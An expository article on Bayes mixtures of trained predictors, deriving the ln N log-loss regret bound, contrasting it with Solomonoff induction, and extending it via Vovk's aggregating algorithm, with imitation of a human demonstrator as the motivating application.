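# Mixing trained predictors with log-loss guarantees, and what the guarantee secures for imitating people

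## Background: predicting a person one step at a time

A sequence predictor is a program that takes everything observed so far and gives a probability to each thing that could come next. A large language model, for example, takes the beginning of a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A mixture runs several predictors and averages their probabilities, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. For some ways of setting the weights, mathematicians have proved that the average never does much worse than the best predictor in the pool. These proofs matter for making a machine act as a particular person would, because one can treat imitation as a prediction problem.

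*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes both the demonstrator (the person the machine should copy) and the imitator as policies. A policy is a rule that turns the whole history of past actions and observations into a probability for each available action. In the simplest version, the imitator estimates the demonstrator's probabilities, draws one action at random from that estimate, receives an observation, adds both to the history and starts again. A language model writes text by the same loop without the observations. It predicts the next token, samples one, appends it and repeats. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning, the most basic kind of imitation learning, which fits a policy to an expert's recorded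 actions.

A machine that imitates a person should output probabilities rather than its single best guess, because a person's choices can vary. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, and for each recommendation she settles four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian options and whether it should have a Michelin star. Her clients like variety, so she varies her answers by intuition, and she couldn't write down the odds she uses. If a client wants vegetarian food two nights in three, an imitator that always chose her most common answer would send him to vegetarian restaurants every night. The imitator therefore needs to copy her odds, but it doesn't need to predict which client will ask next, because the world supplies that.

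### Log loss and the length of a code

Log loss, the usual score for predictions of this kind, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 nats for 1/2, 4.6 nats for 1/100, and infinite if an event occurs that the predictor gave a probability of zero. A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. No predictor has a lower expected log loss than one that gives the true probabilities.

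What makes log loss so convenient is the chain rule of probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each taken given the steps before it, and logarithms turn products into sums. For a predictor q and a text x₁ … xₙ:

−ln q(x₁) − ln q(x₂ | x₁) − … − ln q(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) = −ln q(x₁ … xₙ)

If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/5 and 1/10, its losses are 0.69, 1.61 and 2.30 nats, which add up to about 4.6. The model gives the three words together a probability of 1/100, and minus the natural logarithm of 1/100 is also about 4.6. So anything proved about the probability a predictor gives to a whole history also applies to its total loss.

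The same total is the length of a code for the text. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, describe the coding method, arithmetic coding, as repeated zooming. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the predictor's probabilities for the first symbol. It keeps the piece for the symbol that occurred, divides that piece in proportion to the probabilities for the second symbol, and continues to the end of the text. The final interval's width equals the probability of the whole text, and identifying that interval takes about log₂(1/width) bits. A decoder with the same predictor can repeat the divisions to recover the text. *Lossless Compression* (2025), a paper on evaluating time-series models, puts the overhead at typically less than 2 bits for an entire sequence. Because arithmetic coding is optimal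 in length, the size of the file depends on the quality of the predictor, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) points out.

Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, used this to score 80 language models on a July 2026 collection of newly published text, which the models were unlikely to have met in training. On English fiction Gemma-4-31B, a model with 31 billion parameters, needed 9.17% of the original size. That comes to 0.73 bits, or about half a nat, for each byte of text. Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base, with less than a billion parameters, needed 12.52%. (Neither figure counts the space that the model itself takes up.)

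### Regret and KL divergence

We can't judge how good a loss of half a nat per byte is from the number alone, because some of the loss is unavoidable. If the travel agent chooses a vegetarian place with probability 2/3, even a predictor that assigns exactly this probability loses 0.64 nats per choice on average. Nobody knows the corresponding minimum loss for writers of English fiction.

Theorists therefore compare a learner with some standard, and define regret as the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the standard. When the standard is the true source of the data, the expected regret has a name of its own, KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler): the expected extra log loss from predicting with a distribution Q when the data come from P. In symbols,

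KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

with the sum running over all the possible outcomes x. A predictor that says 1/2 where the agent's true probability is 2/3 pays 0.057 nats extra per recommendation. That is 5.7 nats over a hundred of them, since the chain rule lets these expected excesses add up as well. A predictor that is certain of vegetarian food pays an infinite price, because one time in three the agent does something to which it gave no probability at all.

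The order of the two distributions in a KL divergence matters a good deal for imitation. Suppose a person never takes a certain action and an imitator gives it probability 1/100. The divergence from person to imitator is then about 0.01 nats, while the divergence from imitator to person is infinite. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that a Bayesian imitator can be counted on to make only the divergence from person to imitator small. Low regret means that the imitator gives decent probability to what the person does, but the imitator may still occasionally do something the person never would.

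### The ideal: a mixture over all programs

In principle there is a predictor with low regret against practically everything. Ray Solomonoff proposed it, and Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, gives a clear account of the construction. Take a general-purpose computer and feed it random bits, one fair coin flip after another. Let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with the string x. A particular input of L bits turns up with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so every additional bit halves an input's share, and short programs count for more than long ones. To predict what follows x, divide: the weight of the continuation y is M(xy)/M(x). (These weights can add up to slightly less than one, because some programs print x and then nothing more.)

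Cohen and colleagues describe the same object as a Bayes mixture whose components are all the computable predictors. Each component has a prior weight, its share of the mixture before any data, equal to 2 to the power of minus the length of its program. As data arrive, Bayes' rule turns the prior weights into posterior weights by multiplying each by the probability its component gave to what happened, then rescaling them to sum to one.

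M is an ideal because of a property called dominance. For every computable probability distribution μ, there is a constant c greater than zero such that M(x) ≥ c · μ(x) for every string x. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides shows that M's total log loss exceeds μ's by at most ln(1/c), however long the data run. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the constant as 2 to the minus K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that implements μ on the chosen computer. If that program is 1,000 bits long, M's total loss never exceeds μ's by more than 1,000 bits (693 nats).

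M has a higher loss than some specialized predictors. On an endless string of zeros, a program that always predicts zero has no loss, while M has some. But M's total excess loss stays below a fixed bound as the number of steps grows, so its average excess per step approaches zero. If the data come from a computable distribution, M's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, a result of Solomonoff's that *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents. For imitation, this is about as much as one could ask. If some program computes the probabilities behind a person's choices, M would learn them by watching the person, without being told anything about people beforehand.

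The first problem is that the constant could be enormous. Suppose the shortest program for a given person's odds were a billion bits long. Guessing uniformly has a loss of 8 bits per byte of her writing, which reaches a billion bits after 125 megabytes. Until then, the guarantee relative to her own odds is no better than what uniform guessing achieves, and most people write less than 125 megabytes in a lifetime.

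The other problem is that M cannot be computed. Computing M(x) would require adding up the weights of all the inputs that ever lead the computer to print x, and no general method can distinguish an input that will eventually print x from one that will run forever without doing so. We can only run more inputs for longer to get better and better lower bounds on M(x). *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes this approximation from below as the reply open to defenders of the theory. But a prediction is a ratio of two such quantities, and lower bounds on the numerator and denominator give neither a lower nor an upper bound on the ratio.

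According to *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, no predictor whose probabilities can be computed to any desired accuracy dominates all the computable distributions, so no such predictor can replace M. A program can run any such predictor and, at each step, print the bit to which the predictor gave the lower probability. On that sequence, the predictor loses at least about 0.69 nats at every step. The program that generates the sequence, used as a predictor, loses nothing, so the regret grows without limit.

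### Swapping the programs for models that run

The class of components therefore has to shrink, and one way to shrink it is to cap the components' running time. Cohen and colleagues (2021) observe that their imitator becomes computable if its components are programs that run in linear time, though they call this only marginally more practical. Goldberg and colleagues survey a theory of prediction and compression under time limits, and they say it does not yet give guarantees for actual large language models.

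Another way is to mix N trained models as Solomonoff mixes programs, giving each a prior weight of 1/N. On any data, the mixture's total log loss is at most ln N nats above that of the best model, a gap of at most about 6.9 nats for a thousand models. Solomonoff's guarantee has the same form, but it holds relative to every computable predictor, including the person's own odds if those are computable. The guarantee for N models holds only relative to the best of them, which may be a poor model of the person.

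This worry does not arise under realizability, the assumption that the demonstrator's true distribution is one of the components. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda set up their travel agency example so that this assumption holds. Each of the three clients has four probabilities, and each probability is 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes 3¹², or 531,441, possible agents, and the pool contains a model of all of them, including the real agent. With equal prior weights, the mixture's total log loss can exceed that of a predictor that uses the agent's exact probabilities from the start by at most ln N, which is 13.2 nats.

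Misspecification is the failure of realizability, meaning that no component equals the demonstrator. Suppose one of the agent's habits changes, so that for one client she strictly alternates between vegetarian and non-vegetarian places. All 531,441 components ignore her previous choice. The best of them give a vegetarian place probability 1/3 or 2/3 and lose an average of 0.75 nats per recommendation, whereas a predictor that remembered her last choice would lose nothing after the first recommendation. The mixture is still within 13.2 nats of the best component, as the theorem guarantees, but after a hundred recommendations to this client it is about 75 nats behind the agent herself, and the gap keeps growing.

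Real cases look much like this one. Rohatgi and colleagues mention policies that see only the current state when the expert used the whole history, and models with too little capacity to represent a distribution such as all the text on the internet. In *The Universality Lens*, Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025) assume realizability for their main results and call the assumption arguably not too restrictive, given how large and expressive modern model classes are. That may be fair for the class they have in mind, which contains every setting of a large network's parameters. The assumption is much less plausible for a pool of N trained models, each of which is a single point in such a class.

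Feder and colleagues also describe how the benchmark for regret changes as the assumptions weaken. Under realizability, regret is relative to the true distribution. Under misspecification, it is relative to the component with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. With no assumptions about the data's source, it is relative to the component that, in hindsight, gave the data the highest probability. The ln N bound holds in this last setting, but because it assumes nothing about the demonstrator, it does not indicate how far the best trained model is from a person.

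## A Bayes mixture of N fixed predictors

Take N predictors and number them from 1 to N. Component i gives a whole text x a probability Pᵢ(x). Before seeing any data, choose prior weights w₁ to w_N that are all greater than zero and add up to one. The Bayes mixture gives x the weighted average of the components' probabilities:

M(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + … + w_N P_N(x)

(From here on, M is this finite sum and not Solomonoff's mixture over programs.) No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. For every component i and every text x,

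M(x) ≥ wᵢ · Pᵢ(x)

This is dominance again, with the prior weight as the constant. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln Pᵢ(x) + ln(1/wᵢ)

The left side is the mixture's total log loss on x, and −ln Pᵢ(x) is component i's. The mixture's regret relative to component i is therefore at most ln(1/wᵢ). With equal weights of 1/N, its regret relative to the best component is at most ln N. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) derives the bound in three lines, and Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, call it "arguably the simplest result one can imagine in online learning". The proof assumes nothing about where x comes from, so the inequality holds even if an adversary who knows every component and every weight chooses x.

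A Bayes mixture can't beat its best component in total log loss, though people often combine models hoping to do so. M(x) is an average of the probabilities the components give to x, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Over a whole text, the mixture's loss is therefore at least the best component's loss and at most ln N more.

In data compression, the ln N term corresponds to the length of a header that identifies the best model. Suppose someone has a thousand models and wants to compress a book. She could try them all, write the number of the best one in a 10-bit header, and encode the book with that model. The header's length is log₂ 1,000 bits, rounded up, and log₂ 1,000 bits equals ln 1,000 nats. If she codes with the mixture instead, the file is never longer, apart from rounding, and she can write it in one pass without knowing which model will be best. *Sequential Prediction of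 Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions* (Haussler et al., 1998) describes regret under log loss, for constant predictors, as essentially the number of bits an adaptive code needs minus the number it would have needed had the best predictor been known from the start.

### Updating the weights

The definition of M uses the probability of a whole text, but a predictor sees the text one step at a time. Feder and colleagues concede that the definition may look puzzling for this reason, and they resolve the puzzle with a division. The mixture's probability for the next symbol is M(past followed by next) divided by M(past), and writing out both sums gives

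M(next | past) = Σ vᵢ · Pᵢ(next | past), where vᵢ = wᵢ · Pᵢ(past) / M(past)

The number vᵢ is the posterior weight of component i. Nobody has to recompute it from the whole past at each step, because Bayes' rule carries it forward:

new vᵢ = old vᵢ · Pᵢ(outcome | past) / M(outcome | past)

A component gains weight when it gave the outcome more probability than the mixture did, and loses weight when it gave less. The update doesn't depend on how long the text will be. The product of the mixture's step-by-step probabilities is exactly M(x), because each probability is a ratio whose denominator cancels the numerator of the one before it.

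For example, three components with equal prior weights predict a string of bits. At every step, they give "1" a probability of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. The data are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1.

| Step | Outcome | Weights of the 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 components before the step | Mixture's probability for the outcome | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.600, 0.333, 0.067 | 0.713 | 0.34 |
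| 3 | 0 | 0.757, 0.234, 0.009 | 0.201 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.377, 0.581, 0.042 | 0.634 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.535, 0.459, 0.007 | 0.711 | 0.34 |

The mixture's losses add up to 3.43 nats. The whole-text formula gives the same total. The components assign the string probabilities of 0.06561, 0.03125 and 0.00009, which average 0.0323, and the negative logarithm of that average is 3.43. The best component, which uses 0.9, loses 2.72 nats. The regret is therefore 0.71 nats, within the limit of ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

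The regret is smaller than the limit because it is still uncertain which component is best. Rearranging the formula for the posterior weight shows that the regret relative to any component is exactly ln(posterior weight / prior weight). After the fifth bit, the leading component's weight has risen from 0.333 to 0.677, so the regret relative to it is ln(0.677/0.333), or about 0.71. This regret would reach the limit, ln 3, only if that component had all the weight.

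Updating the weights is essential. Averaging the three components with constant weights of one third gives a prediction of 1/2 at every step and loses 3.47 nats on these five bits, which is hardly worse than the Bayes mixture. But on a thousand bits of which 900 are ones, the constant blend loses 693 nats, the best component 325, and the Bayes mixture at most 326.2. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) gives the general comparison. The Bayes mixture's excess loss over the best component is at most minus the logarithm of that component's prior weight, while the bound on a constant blend's excess loss over the best constant weights in hindsight is proportional to the number of steps.

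### Large pools and unequal weights

The bound grows very slowly with the number of components, from 6.9 nats for a thousand to 13.8 nats for a million. Each figure is a total for the whole sequence, so over a million tokens, 6.9 nats comes to about seven millionths of a nat per token.

Unequal weights make the limit smaller for some components and larger for others. Someone who expects one particular model to win can give it half the weight and divide the other half among the remaining 999. If the guess is right, the regret is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If it is wrong, the limit is 7.6 nats, barely more than with equal weights. Reid, Frongillo and Williamson (2014), in *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating*, read the bound as a price for the initial guess: it measures how far the prior was from a prior with all its weight on the best component. (They treat the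 Bayes mixture as the log-loss case of Vovk's aggregating algorithm, which also handles other losses.)

Trained models often come in families, such as successive checkpoints of one training run, whose members predict almost alike. When the best predictor has near-copies in the pool, their prior weights add up, which can give a smaller regret bound than counting the best predictor alone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 equally weighted components have total losses within 1 nat of the best. Keeping all 100 of their terms in the mixture's sum bounds the regret by ln 10 + 1, or 3.3 nats, while keeping only the best component's term gives ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Feder and colleagues use the same step for infinitely many components. Their bound depends on the combined prior weight of all the components that are close to the true distribution in KL divergence, so the size of the whole pool hardly matters.

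### Why no other method can improve on ln N

Suppose N = 2ᵏ and each component predicts a different k-bit string with certainty. Any predictor, Bayesian or not, assigns the N strings probabilities that add up to one, so it gives at least one of them a probability of 1/N or less. On that string the predictor's loss is at least ln N and the matching component's loss is zero, so the predictor's regret is at least ln N.

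Suppose there are N = 2^k components, each predicting a different k-bit string with certainty. The equal-weight mixture has a regret of exactly ln N on every string. At each bit, half of the remaining components predict 1 and half predict 0, so the mixture predicts 1/2, loses ln 2 and eliminates the half that were wrong. With k = 10 there are 1,024 components, and after ten bits the mixture has lost ln 1,024 ≈ 6.93 nats and only the correct component remains.

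Real components disagree less sharply, and for them the lowest achievable limit on regret is below ln N. Let S be the sum, over all texts of a given length, of the highest probability that any component gives each text. No predictor can give every text more than this highest probability divided by S, because its probabilities would then add up to more than one. So every predictor has a regret of at least ln S on at least one text. For the three components above and strings of five bits, S is 2.46 and ln S is 0.90 nats. The mixture's largest regret is 1.05 nats, on a string of five identical bits.

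A predictor that gave each text exactly its maximum divided by S would save those 0.15 nats. Building it requires fixing the length of the text in advance and adding up the maximums of all texts of that length, which for a thousand bits means 2¹⁰⁰⁰ terms. Information theorists call S the Shtarkov sum, and it is mostly useful for proving limits. *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* (2022) bases its lower bounds for large classes of predictors on it.

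### When the demonstrator is one of the components

Nothing so far has involved the person behind the data. Suppose now that realizability holds, so that component d gives the demonstrator's true probabilities. On every history, the regret relative to component d is at most ln(1/w_d). That regret is a sum over the steps of ln( P_d(action | past) / M(action | past) ). When the demonstrator draws her action from P_d, the expected value of each term, given the past, is by definition the KL divergence from her distribution to the mixture's. Taking expectations of the whole sum gives

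E Σₜ KL( P_d(· | past at t) ‖ M(· | past at t) ) ≤ ln(1/w_d)

Because the right side does not depend on the number of steps, the expected divergences from the demonstrator to the mixture sum to at most ln(1/w_d) however long she continues. The mixture's predictions must therefore come to match hers on nearly all steps.

Foster and Rakhlin prove this in a form that suits imitation. At each step the learner receives a description of the situation and then predicts a response. The situations can be arbitrary, even chosen by an adversary who watches the learner's predictions. Only the responses have to follow the true distribution. The travel agent's limit of 13.2 nats therefore covers her whole career, whichever clients call and in whatever order.

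Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, state a version that is easier to picture. The sum of the squared differences between two sets of probabilities is at most the KL divergence between them, so the expected total of these squared differences over all time is at most ln(1/w_d). The expected number of steps on which the mixture is off by more than ε is therefore at most ln(1/w_d)/ε². For the travel agent and an error of 0.1, that is about 1,300 recommendations. Poland and Hutter caution that the errors need not shrink steadily, so we can't tell from the bound when the bad steps will occur, and some may come very late.

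If no component equals the demonstrator, the bound on divergence from her no longer holds, but Foster and Rakhlin give a guarantee for data drawn independently from one source. They run the mixture over T examples and average its T successive versions into a single fixed predictor. The expected log loss of this predictor on a fresh example is at most ln N / T above that of the best component. With 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, the excess is below 0.0007 nats per example, measured against the best component rather than the source.

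### Mixing or picking one

A simpler policy is to use only the model with the best record. In its Bayesian form, the learner picks the component with the largest posterior weight after each outcome and uses only its prediction for the next step. Poland and Hutter point out that much of machine learning works roughly this way, since people train a neural network with some penalty against overfitting, which amounts to searching for the most probable model, and then predict with that network alone.

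Poland and Hutter assume realizability and compare the two policies by their expected squared errors, summed over all time. The mixture's total is at most ln(1/w), where w is the true component's prior weight. The total for the single most probable component is at most 21/w. With the 531,441 travel agents, these bounds are 13.2 and about 11 million. Cohen and colleagues likewise report that error bounds tend to be of order log(1/w) for Bayesian prediction and 1/w for the most probable model.

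Upper bounds alone don't prove that picking one component is worse, so Poland and Hutter construct a case where it is. There are 1,000 components with equal weights. Component 1 predicts zeros forever, component 2 predicts a one and then zeros forever, component 3 predicts two ones and then zeros, and so on up to component 999. Component 1,000 predicts ones forever and is the true component. Each observed one eliminates a single component and leaves the others tied. A learner who breaks ties by choosing the lowest-numbered remaining component predicts a zero with certainty 999 times in a row and is wrong every time. The mixture assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to a zero at the first step, 1/999 at the second, and so on, for a total loss of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

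Tie-breaking might explain this result, so Poland and Hutter also consider a policy that finds the best component separately for each possible next symbol and rescales the results to add up to one. In this example it still loses 692 nats, because it predicts 1/2 for 999 steps.

The example is artificial, and picking one component often has much less error than the limit allows. In another of Poland and Hutter's examples, the data are fair coin flips and the pool contains the fair coin and coins whose biases approach 1/2. The total error is again proportional to 1/w, but it is spread over a number of steps that grows exponentially with 1/w, and the error at any one step soon becomes small. They call this behaviour tolerable in practice and report that favourable cases are typical for independent draws if the prior weights fall off quickly enough.

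Relying on a single component can do more harm under log loss than under squared error, because that component may give probability zero to something that then happens. In Poland and Hutter's example, the two components are a fair coin and a coin that always lands on 0, and the true coin is the fair one. Half the time the first flip is a 0. The second component is then the more probable, and a learner who relies on it gives a 1 no probability, so the expected loss is infinite. The mixture still has a third of its weight on the fair coin, so it gives a 1 probability 1/6.

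Without realizability, the component with the best record so far can be the wrong choice at every step. Foster and Rakhlin show this for a learner who counts mistakes, and their construction carries over to log loss. In a simple example, one component always gives "1" probability 0.9, the other always gives it 0.1, and the data alternate 1, 0, 1, 0. The learner uses whichever component has the best record and breaks ties in favour of the 0.1 component. It uses the 0.1 component before every 1, because the two are then tied, and the 0.9 component before every 0, because that one is then ahead. It therefore gives every outcome probability 0.1 and loses 230 nats in a hundred steps. Either component used throughout loses 120 nats, and so does the mixture.

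Keeping all the components protects against choosing one too early. This helps most when there is little evidence or when the leading components have similar posterior weights. The advantage fades once one component has nearly all the posterior weight, because the mixture then predicts almost the same thing as that component alone.

### What a trained model must satisfy to be a component

Each component's probabilities for the possible next outcomes must sum to one. If they could sum to more, a component could give every outcome probability 1 and never incur any loss, and regret relative to it would be meaningless. Language models meet this condition because their final operation, the softmax, turns scores into positive numbers that sum to one. All the components must also assign probabilities to the same set of outcomes. Two models that divide text into different tokens don't meet this second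 condition.

A component must produce its probabilities before it has access to the outcome, but it may use everything that came earlier. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi build this requirement into their basic model of prediction in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*. A component can even keep training on the incoming text, because the derivation needs only a probability for each next symbol given the past. Its parameters may change as long as the rule for getting from the past to a prediction is fixed.

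Zero probabilities are allowed but dangerous. If a component gives probability zero to something that happens, its posterior weight becomes zero and stays there, because each update multiplies the old weight. Cohen and colleagues report that in one run of the travel agency example, the data had eliminated the value 1 for nine of the agent's twelve probabilities after 1,000 steps; a single "no" is enough to eliminate that value. The elimination is right in that example because the pool contains the true agent. But a good, imperfect language model could lose all its weight over one misprint, and if every component gave the misprint probability zero, the mixture's loss would be infinite. The bound would still hold, but only because the best component's loss would also be infinite.

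The remedy is to put a floor under each component's probabilities P by replacing them with (1 − ε)P + ε/V, where V is the number of possible outcomes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and ε equal to one millionth, every token gets a probability of at least 10⁻¹¹, so the loss at any step is at most 25.3 nats. The floor raises a component's own loss by at most about one nat per million tokens. Adding one extra component that gives every token the same probability is simpler but protects less. The mixture's loss on the misprint would be finite, but every language model would drop to zero weight, leaving the extra component with all the weight from then on.

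A component's loss on its own training data must not count towards its weight. The inequality M(x) ≥ wᵢPᵢ(x) still holds if x is the text on which component i was trained, but the loss then measures memorisation and tells us little about how the component will predict new text. Suppose model A has memorised a text of 1,000 tokens and loses 0.1 nats per token on it, while model B has never seen the text and loses 3. On new text, A loses 3.5 nats per token and B loses 3. If the weights start equal, updating them on A's training text makes A's weight e²⁹⁰⁰ times B's. It then takes 5,800 tokens of new text for the weights to become equal again, and by then the mixture has lost about 2,900 nats more than B on that text. Had the weights been equal at the start of the new text, the mixture's loss could never have exceeded B's by more than 0.69 nats.

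So the weights should change only on data that no component has trained on. This is hard to guarantee for large language models, because their developers seldom publish the full training data. The safest choice is text written after the last component finished training. Tan, Li and Shen scored their 80 models on newly published text for the same reason.

### Running cost, and what the mixture dominates

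Every component has to run at every step, because Bayes' rule multiplies each component's weight by the probability it gave the outcome. A mixture of 1,000 language models with a billion parameters each takes about 2 terabytes to store at 16 bits per parameter, and roughly 2 trillion arithmetic operations to run for each token. The mixing takes far less computation. Averaging the models' probabilities over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 100 million multiplications, and updating the weights takes a thousand, one per model. *Soft-Bayes* (2019) revisits another update whose time per step is also proportional to N, but which aims to compete with the best blend of the components, a stronger standard than the best single one. A program should store the weights as logarithms, because a text with a total loss of 1,000 nats has a probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁴, too small for ordinary floating-point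 numbers.

Running the mixture can take less computation as data accumulate, because one can remove a component once its posterior weight is negligible and rescale the other weights to sum to one. Rescaling only raises those weights, so the bound relative to each remaining component still holds. However, the guarantee relative to the removed component is lost, and the mixture can't use that component again even if it would have been the best predictor of some later stretch of text.

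Running N models takes much more computation than running one, but the amount is finite and known in advance, unlike the computation for Solomonoff's mixture. The mixture is guaranteed to dominate the N named models. The bound covers no other model, not even a slightly better-trained version of one of the N, unless that model's total loss on the data happens to be close to a component's. An infinite pool is possible in theory, as with the linear-time programs of Cohen and colleagues. Feder and colleagues suggest a more practical way to cover a large class, which is to train several copies of a network with a noisy form of gradient descent, so that the results are samples from the posterior over all parameter settings, and combine them as an ensemble. The ln N bound then holds relative to the trained copies, while any guarantee relative to other parameter settings depends on how well the samples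 represent the posterior.

A program that always prints the bit to which M assigns the lower probability defeats M, and the same construction works against every computable predictor. M's regret relative to that program grows without limit. Its regret relative to the best of the N models is still at most ln N, because none of them predicts the sequence much better than M does.

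## Vovk's aggregating algorithm for other losses

The proof of the ln N bound relied on log losses adding up to the logarithm of a single probability. Other losses don't have this property, but they are sometimes a better choice. Log loss can be infinite, whereas the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (counted as 0 or 1) never exceeds 1. Many predictions, such as tomorrow's temperature, also aren't probabilities. In 1990 Vladimir Vovk published an algorithm that extends the Bayes mixture to other losses. For some of them its regret stays below a constant, as under log loss, but for others no algorithm can achieve that.

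### The algorithm

A prediction problem in Vovk's sense consists of a set of possible outcomes, a set of permitted predictions, and a loss function λ(γ, ω), which gives the loss of prediction γ when the outcome is ω. The learner chooses prior weights wᵢ and a learning rate η > 0, which sets how strongly past losses change the weights. Adamskiy, Bellotti and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregating Algorithm for Prediction of Packs*, write the procedure as a loop. At each step, after the components have announced their predictions γ₁ to γ_N, the learner does the following:

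1. Give component i a weight pᵢ proportional to wᵢ · exp(−η × its total loss so far), scaled so that the weights sum to one.
2. For every possible outcome ω, compute g(ω) = −(1/η) ln Σ pᵢ exp(−η λ(γᵢ, ω)).
3. Announce a permitted prediction γ whose loss λ(γ, ω) is at most g(ω) for every ω.
4. Observe the outcome and add each component's loss to its total.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Loss Aggregation and an Adapted Aggregating Algorithm* (Cabrera Pacheco, Derr and Williamson, 2024) calls g a pseudo-prediction. g lists a target loss for each outcome, but there may be no permitted prediction with exactly those losses, so the learner must replace g with a permitted prediction whose loss is no higher than the target on any outcome. A loss is η-mixable if this is possible for any component predictions and weights, and mixable if it is η-mixable for some η above zero.

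Suppose the loss is the squared difference, the learning rate η is 2, and two components predict whether it will rain. One has weight 0.8 and gives rain probability 0, and the other has weight 0.2 and gives rain probability 1. The target losses are 0.095 if it stays dry and 0.588 if it rains. A forecast of p loses p² on a dry day and (1 − p)² on a wet one, so any p between 0.233 and 0.308 meets both targets. The weighted average of the two predictions is 0.2, which misses the wet-day target because it would lose 0.64. So under square loss with η = 2, using the weighted average as the forecast can break the rule in step 3.

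### Why the regret stays below (ln N)/η

Let W be the sum of wᵢ · exp(−η × component i's total loss) over all components. W starts at 1, because the prior weights sum to 1 and nobody has lost anything yet. Substituting the weights from step 1 into the formula in step 2 shows that the target loss for the outcome that actually occurs is

g(ω) = (1/η) · (ln W before the step − ln W after the step)

Adding these up over T steps, every intermediate value of ln W appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the sum collapses to −(1/η) ln W at the end. The learner's loss is never above the target, so its total is at most this much. W is at least as large as any one of its terms, as in the proof of dominance, which gives

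learner's total loss ≤ component i's total loss + (1/η) ln(1/wᵢ)

With equal prior weights on the N components, the regret relative to the best component is at most (ln N)/η. This bound doesn't depend on the number of steps, and the algorithm doesn't need that number in advance.

Under log loss with η = 1, exp(−λ) is the probability that a component gave to the outcome. The weights in step 1 are then the Bayesian posterior weights, and g(ω) is minus the logarithm of the components' weighted average probability for ω. The Bayes mixture's losses equal these targets exactly, and no other prediction meets them all. Smaller learning rates also work under log loss, but they raise the limit, for example to 2 ln N when η = 1/2. Larger learning rates don't work. Suppose η = 2 and two equally weighted components are certain of opposite outcomes. Both target losses are then 0.35 nats, and meeting them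 would require giving each outcome a probability of about 0.71, but the two probabilities can't sum to more than 1.

### Square loss

Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2019), in *Integral Mixability*, show that for square loss, when predictions and outcomes both lie between l and r, the largest usable learning rate is 2/(r − l)². This limits regret to ((r − l)²/2) · ln N. For outcomes of 0 and 1, the limit is half of ln N, or about 3.5 for a thousand components. For temperatures between −10 and 30 degrees, with ten weather models, it is 1,842 squared degrees, or about half a squared degree per day over ten years of daily forecasts.

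Korotin and colleagues also give a formula for the replacement step. When the outcomes are 0 and 1, the formula reduces to 1/2 + (g(0) − g(1))/2, which gives 0.253 in the rain example. A learner can use the plain weighted average instead if it divides the learning rate by four, but this quadruples the regret limit.

A learner that doesn't know the interval in advance can adjust η as larger values appear. *Online Algorithm for Aggregating Experts' Predictions with Unbounded Quadratic Loss* (2025) gives a regret bound of (2 ln N + 1)B², where B grows with the size of the values seen so far. If the learner knew from the start that all values would lie between −B and B, the bound would be 2B² ln N.

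The Brier score extends squared error to more than two outcomes by adding up the squared errors of all the probabilities. In *Prediction With Expert Advice For The Brier Game*, Vovk and Zhdanov (2009) prove that the largest learning rate for this loss is 1. To test the algorithm, they turned the betting odds of eight bookmakers on 8,999 English football matches into probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, and did the same with four bookmakers and 10,087 tennis matches. The algorithm's regret is guaranteed to be at most 2.08 for football and 1.39 for tennis. In both cases its total loss stayed close to that of whichever bookmaker had the lowest total loss so far. They describe the limit as rather tight for tennis and not excessively loose for football.

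Many football matches take place simultaneously, so a real forecaster couldn't update the weights after each one. Adamskiy and colleagues study this problem, using monthly batches of house sales as their main example. They treat a batch of K outcomes as a single outcome and divide the learning rate by K, which multiplies the regret limit by K. For a wide class of losses, no method can avoid this factor in the worst case. But when Vovk and Zhdanov held the bookmakers' weights fixed during simultaneous matches, the results looked almost the same.

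### Absolute loss, and what goes wrong without mixability

The absolute loss of a forecast p is |p − ω|, which is p if the outcome is 0 and 1 − p if it is 1. Take two equally weighted components, one predicting 0 and the other 1. With η = 1, the target loss is 0.38 for either outcome. But the two possible losses of any forecast add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more, and no forecast meets both targets. Lowering η raises the targets toward 0.5, but they stay below it for every positive η, so absolute loss is not mixable at any learning rate.

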